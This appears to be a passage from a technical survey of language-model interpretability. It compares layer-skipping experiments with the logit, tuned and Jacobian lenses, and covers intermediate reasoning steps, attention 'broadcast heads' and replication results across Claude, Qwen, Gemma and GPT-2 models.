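Skipping half the layers hardly affected mathematics but cut the HotpotQA score almost in half. This is probably because the model writes out its solution to a mathematics problem, and each token it writes goes through all the layers, while a HotpotQA answer is short and depends on details in a long prompt. Csordás and colleagues ran their main test on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, so on other kinds of text later positions may depend on layers somewhat above the middle.

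Other variants confirm that the late layers must attend to the prompt. When the skipped layers had no keys and values for the prompt, Qwen3-VL's scores on both tests fell to about 2% or less. Skipping the first third of the layers instead of the last third lowered the scores just as much. When the last prompt token also skipped the late layers, the HotpotQA score fell to 11.5%, because that token's state produces the first word of the answer.

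*PDTrim* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that models are more sensitive to pruning while they process the prompt than while they generate text. It argues that an error in processing the prompt affects all its positions at once, whereas an error in generation begins at a single token. This argument doesn't distinguish between layers, so it is consistent with the collapse that follows when the prompt skips the early layers, but doesn't show that the late ones matter. *TokenGate* (2026), a pruning system, goes further than *SwiftKV* for part of the prompt. Above a certain layer, it stores no keys or values for the prompt tokens it classifies as dispensable, so the model can attend to them only in the lower layers.

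### Flat predictions at different depths

Suppose that in an 80-layer model, the decoded prediction at some position barely changes from layer 10 to layer 15 and again from layer 60 to layer 65. The lower layers are plausibly computing information for later positions. At least 65 layers can still read what they add, and in most of the models tested, later positions depend heavily on layers at such depths. In Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens also shows hardly any progress towards the final output across these layers.

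This does not prove that these layers are pre-caching. Early layers also matter to the prediction at their own position, so layers where the decoded prediction stays flat may be preparing for a change in a later layer. None of these experiments selected layers for their flat decoded predictions and then compared the damage to predictions at the same position with the damage at later positions.

Work for later positions is a much weaker explanation for the upper stretch. At least 15 layers could read what these layers add, but in most tests what lower layers had written was enough. It makes more sense to look first for effects at the same position, such as a change in confidence, a new order among the runners-up, or information that a later layer will use there. If there are none, the layers may be idle on that text, though skipping them together is a better test than skipping them one at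 a time.

The depth at which a position stops serving later ones varies. It was near the middle for Llama 3.1 on mathematics, around two-thirds of the way up for capitals, and close to the top for Mistral on SQuAD. It also depends on training. When Kapl and colleagues ran the later-positions test on their 24-layer models, those that had gained layers during training relied more on late layers for later positions than the ordinary model did, most clearly on mathematics. The added layers came in blocks of four, and skipping the second layer of a block especially disrupted the third.

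The training objective may also matter. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic from scratch, the models used more of their layers to process the problem if they weren't also trained to predict the wording of the question. Further training on arithmetic had a more limited effect on Llama 3.2 3B, an already trained model, which then used more depth only for the last one or two tokens before its answer.

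All of these tests used open models, so they do not show where the boundary lies in the leading commercial ones.

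## Intermediate reasoning steps that the tuned lens misses and the Jacobian lens shows

The tuned lens can show a model's final answer while the model is still working out the facts that lead to it. Gurnee and colleagues found this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly on the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a new method called the Jacobian lens. This makes a long run of layers with little change in the tuned lens's prediction even weaker evidence that those layers are idle.

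### How the Jacobian lens works

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, the entry in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of the final state changes per unit of change in coordinate j of the state after layer l, for a very small change. A change at position t can also affect the final states at later positions, through attention. The Jacobian lens therefore uses an average:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

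The average runs over many texts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The lens then applies the model's own output step:

Jacobian lens(h(l)) = softmax( W_U Norm( J_l h(l) ) )

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J_l is the identity. Unlike the tuned lens's translators, J_l needs no training, because one can compute it by backpropagation. Gurnee and colleagues computed J_l as an average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, but in their tests ten texts were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the state that enters the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise.

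The Jacobian for a single text depends on how the model uses a concept in that text. Averaging over unrelated texts keeps the effects that the concept usually has. The top tokens are therefore words that the state tends to make the model output, now or later, and the lens isn't meant to predict the next token.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, explain how this differs from the logit lens. Because a layer only adds to the state, its own Jacobian is I + D, where I is the identity and D is the slope of the addition. For two layers, the product is

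(I + D₂)(I + D₁) = I + D₁ + D₂ + D₂D₁

The logit lens keeps only the I, which is the direct effect. The other terms are the effects that pass through later layers.

The Hydra effect example shows what these terms contribute. Layer 1 adds 4 to the score of "baseball", and each of the two later layers cancels half of any increase. The Jacobian of those two layers is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is layer 1's total effect. The match is exact only because the later layers are linear in that range. In a real model, slopes may poorly predict the effect of removing a layer, because removal is a large change. J_l is also an average, so it may not fit the text being analyzed.

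### A slope instead of a regression

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he explains why a Jacobian and a regression can give different readings of the same state. A regression asks what the final state will probably contain, given the present one. It therefore includes whatever later layers usually compute from a concept. A Jacobian measures the effect of having very slightly more of the concept, which is too small a change to set off that further computation. (The tuned lens is not strictly a regression onto the final state, as the method of Yom Din and colleagues is, but the argument applies to both.)

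For example, suppose a state has one coordinate for "Mars" and one for "red", which the unembedding uses as the logits of those words. A later MLP adds 3 to the "red" coordinate whenever the "Mars" coordinate is above 0.5. In texts about Mars, the state is (1, 0) before the MLP and (1, 3) after it. In other texts, both coordinates stay at zero. A regression on these states predicts that the final "red" coordinate is three times the earlier "Mars" coordinate, so it decodes (1, 0) as (1, 3) and puts "red" first. But raising the "Mars" coordinate from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change what the MLP adds, so the Jacobian is the identity and the Jacobian lens puts "Mars" first.

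The two methods differ here because the MLP acts like a switch. If it added three times the first coordinate instead, both would put "red" first. But the Jacobian lens averages over texts, so if the MLP responds this way in only one text in a hundred, say when someone asks about a colour, the average slope is 0.03 and the lens still puts "Mars" first.

### "Mars" before "red"

To answer one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the model has to identify Mars, which the prompt doesn't name, and give its colour. They applied all three lenses at 25 evenly spaced layers. Layer numbers for Claude models are percentages of depth, from 0 to 100.

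| Lens | Top decoded tokens, from lower to higher layers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

The settling layer is 38 under the tuned lens, and more than half of the network appears to change nothing. The Jacobian lens shows the top token changing twice in that range.

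Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the translator infers from early signs what kind of token the answer will be, and then picks the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at layer 38 doesn't mean that the state already contains the answer, because red may just be a likely colour. One could test this by asking about planets of other colours and checking whether the tuned lens still begins with "red". On prompts like these, "Mars" does appear at lower ranks in some layers of the tuned lens, so looking only at the top token hides the intermediate step even where the lens shows it.

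A list of plausible words doesn't prove that the model uses them, so the researchers tested this by swapping pairs of words in the residual stream. Each row of W_U J_l is a direction in the residual stream for one token. The researchers measured how much of the state lay along the directions for two tokens, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

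The swap might change the answer directly if the direction for "spider" contains a little of "eight". But swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests the model uses "spider" before it has computed "eight".

The best evidence for sequential steps comes from arithmetic, because the researchers confirmed it without the lens. Opus 4.5 was given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" to complete. Under the Jacobian lens, 21 reached first place at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer 49 only in the last layers. The researchers then computed the average difference between the model's states for prompts with different intermediate results, and added this difference at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, and changing the 42 only around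 layer 79. Layers near these depths therefore do computation that the current prediction needs, regardless of what the tuned lens shows there.

### Tests with known intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that was neither in the text nor the predicted next token. The sets covered multi-step questions, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The later forum post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives examples of some of these types. For "We made a reservation at our favorite resturant", the concept is "restaurant". For a first line about a wagging tail that "came bounding through the fog", the concept is the rhyme "dog".

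A lens recovers a concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. The researchers combined the results for different values of k into a score that is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and associations but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the researchers applied it at a full stop and a newline.

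This comparison puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage because the concept always differs from the predicted token, so a lens that correctly ranks the prediction first can't also rank the concept first. The interventions don't have this problem. Besides the difference in erasure effects described earlier, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions in all three Claude models. Still, Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens's main directions closely match those that matter to the model, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* overstates the difference when it describes the two older lenses as largely useless for interventions.

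The ranking reverses when the test is agreement with the model's own next-token prediction. The tuned lens, which is trained for this agreement, was the best at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues count this as an advantage, since they want to see what leads to the output. But for anyone studying where a prediction settles, a change in the Jacobian lens's top token doesn't mean that the prediction has changed.

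In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, no two of the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses agree on the top token, and the tuned lens's advantage there comes from its bias vector. Between layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens begins to recover concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. From about layer 62, the Jacobian and logit lens readings converge, while the tuned lens continues to show the eventual output. All three agree in the last few layers.

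### Effects at the present position and at later ones

J_l combines a state's effect on the output at its own position with its effects on the outputs at later positions. Computing these separately could reveal work that the other lenses can't show. In the modified two-coordinate example, layer 1 writes a 3 that only the next position uses. A Jacobian restricted to the present position gives A a probability of 0.62 both before and after layer 1, so the layer appears to do nothing. A Jacobian restricted to the next position has a slope of −1 from the second coordinate to the logit difference, so layer 1 lowers A's probability from 0.5 to 0.05.

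Gurnee and colleagues tested only how well both versions recovered and erased known concepts in Sonnet 4.5, and didn't use either version to look for layers that serve later positions. They report fairly consistent results across all their variants, but Nanda thinks the same results show that the versions restricted to one position only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that the rest of the gain comes from including later positions. His view fits the example of a model that recalls "basketball" at "Jordan".

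He cautions that the scores count a concept found at any layer, so they may hide an advantage in the middle layers if the same concept is still present in late layers where the logit lens works well. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at individual readings, they did see such an advantage for the version restricted to the present position.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. The largest Jacobians are those from a position to itself and those involving a few particular positions. The paper proposes using only these pairs and treats the rest as noise. But a larger Jacobian isn't necessarily more useful, so this doesn't settle whether later positions explain the lens's advantage. A few positions with very large Jacobians could also distort the average, which may be why some researchers leave out the first tokens of each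 text.

### Removing the heads that copy these concepts

If states contain concepts that later positions can use, some attention heads should copy those concepts. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such heads in the weights of Sonnet 4.5. They scored each head on how much it amplifies the Jacobian lens's directions compared with random ones, and on how similar a direction remains after the head copies it. They call heads between layers 38 and 92 "broadcast heads" if they rank in the top 1% on both scores. Most broadcast heads are in the first half of those layers.

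They then set the output of these heads to zero at every position and compared the results with removing equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers:

| | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens that stay in the top 25 | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the model's top next token changes | 5% | 2% |

The first row shows the middle layers where the effect was greatest. Removing the broadcast heads replaced a third of the lens's top tokens there but left 95% of the model's own top predictions unchanged. A researcher who checked only the next token on ordinary text might conclude that these heads do very little.

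The broadcast heads do matter when the model needs the information they copy to continue the text. In another test, the researchers added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to the model's states at the user's message, and the model later had to name the concept. It succeeded in 54% of trials with all its heads and in 9% without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads did not lower the success rate.

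The drop to 67% partly results from the experiment's design, because the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the directions that the lens uses. The test with "lightning" also uses those directions. The 5% figure includes only changes to the top token, so the heads may affect probabilities at many more positions.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar contrast when they intervened on the states themselves. At each position in a range of layers, they erased the ten most active directions, except those for tokens among the model's top ten predictions. With the widest range, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice exam scores barely changed. Most predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could then read intermediate results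 from the text.

### What the Jacobian lens misses

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can't show a concept that takes several tokens. When the intermediate concept was "photosynthesis", it showed at best "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built another lens for longer words, using the average state just before the model would output each word. It could decode "photosynthesis", but in early layers it sometimes showed the answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does. This second lens is also fitted to predict what comes next, so its failure supports the idea that fitting a lens to the output hides the intermediate steps.

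In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise. The states there may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average slopes may be too crude over so many layers. The R-lens, a variant meant for early layers, offers some evidence for the second explanation. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that, averaged over layers and types of prompt, the R-lens has the known concept among its top ten tokens more often than the Jacobian lens does. This advantage grows with model size, and the smallest models showed none. However, an average over all layers doesn't show whether the gain comes from the early ones.

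Some computations don't appear in the Jacobian lens at any layer. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in each line. It broke the lines correctly in nearly all of 11 passages, but numbers were almost entirely absent from the lens's top tokens, and swapping the directions for numbers didn't move the line breaks. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked for the count instead, numbers appeared and the same swap changed its answer. The first addition in the arithmetic problem also seems not to use these directions. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed the result 21, but swapping 4 or 17 for another number had essentially no effect. A layer that does such computations could therefore appear inactive in all three lenses.

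A concept can also appear among a lens's top tokens without affecting the output. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among the top tokens whether the model had to name a famous author in that language or just continue the text. Exchanging "Spanish" and "French" changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

Because J_l is an average over many texts, the Jacobian lens can show a concept that does nothing in the current text, such as "Spanish", if it often matters in others. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which tests models that run the same layers repeatedly, therefore seems too broad in arguing that the lens cannot show content that isn't currently influencing the next token. The argument does hold for information that hardly ever affects the model's output.

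### Replications and newer tests

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They averaged over 25 texts and left out the first four tokens of each, whose states were unusually long. The results for translation and misspelled words held up. Scores for associations were poor, but the test accepted only one word as correct. Nanda counts the association results as a success because of this and because related words ranked much higher than other words.

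The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes by the team or to the weaker model. On multi-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have similar directions, so the model may not need a separate step. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated. However, the Qwen results only weakly support the claim that matters most here, that layers with a settled prediction contain a sequence of necessary steps. The good evidence for that claim comes from Claude models.

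A small test on the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B agrees better with the original. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, applied the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The result comes from a single prompt, and the article reports no intervention on Gemma.

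The Jacobian lens did badly on GPT-2 in the blog post mentioned earlier for its check on word frequency. The post compared how high each lens ranked the model's eventual top token. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Using more texts didn't help the Jacobian lens, but leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved its typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, still far behind the logit lens.

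That comparison measures agreement with the next token, and the Jacobian lens also came last on this measure in Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The post found that the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting each of the five tokens after the next one, which is harder to explain because its average includes effects on later positions. Neither test used prompts with a known intermediate step, so the lens might still recover such steps in GPT-2, if models this small use them at all.

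More recent work changes how the Jacobian is averaged or applies the lens to other tasks. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each, which should help where a single average blurs together very different texts. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) uses the lens to choose which layers to delete, partly by combining it with the Block Influence score of Men and colleagues. With eight layers removed, the layers chosen with one combined score ranged from 37% to 86% of the depth and those chosen with another from 24% to 90%, a wider range than with scores based on the lens alone. Which layers look dispensable therefore depends on how the lens's readings are turned into a score.
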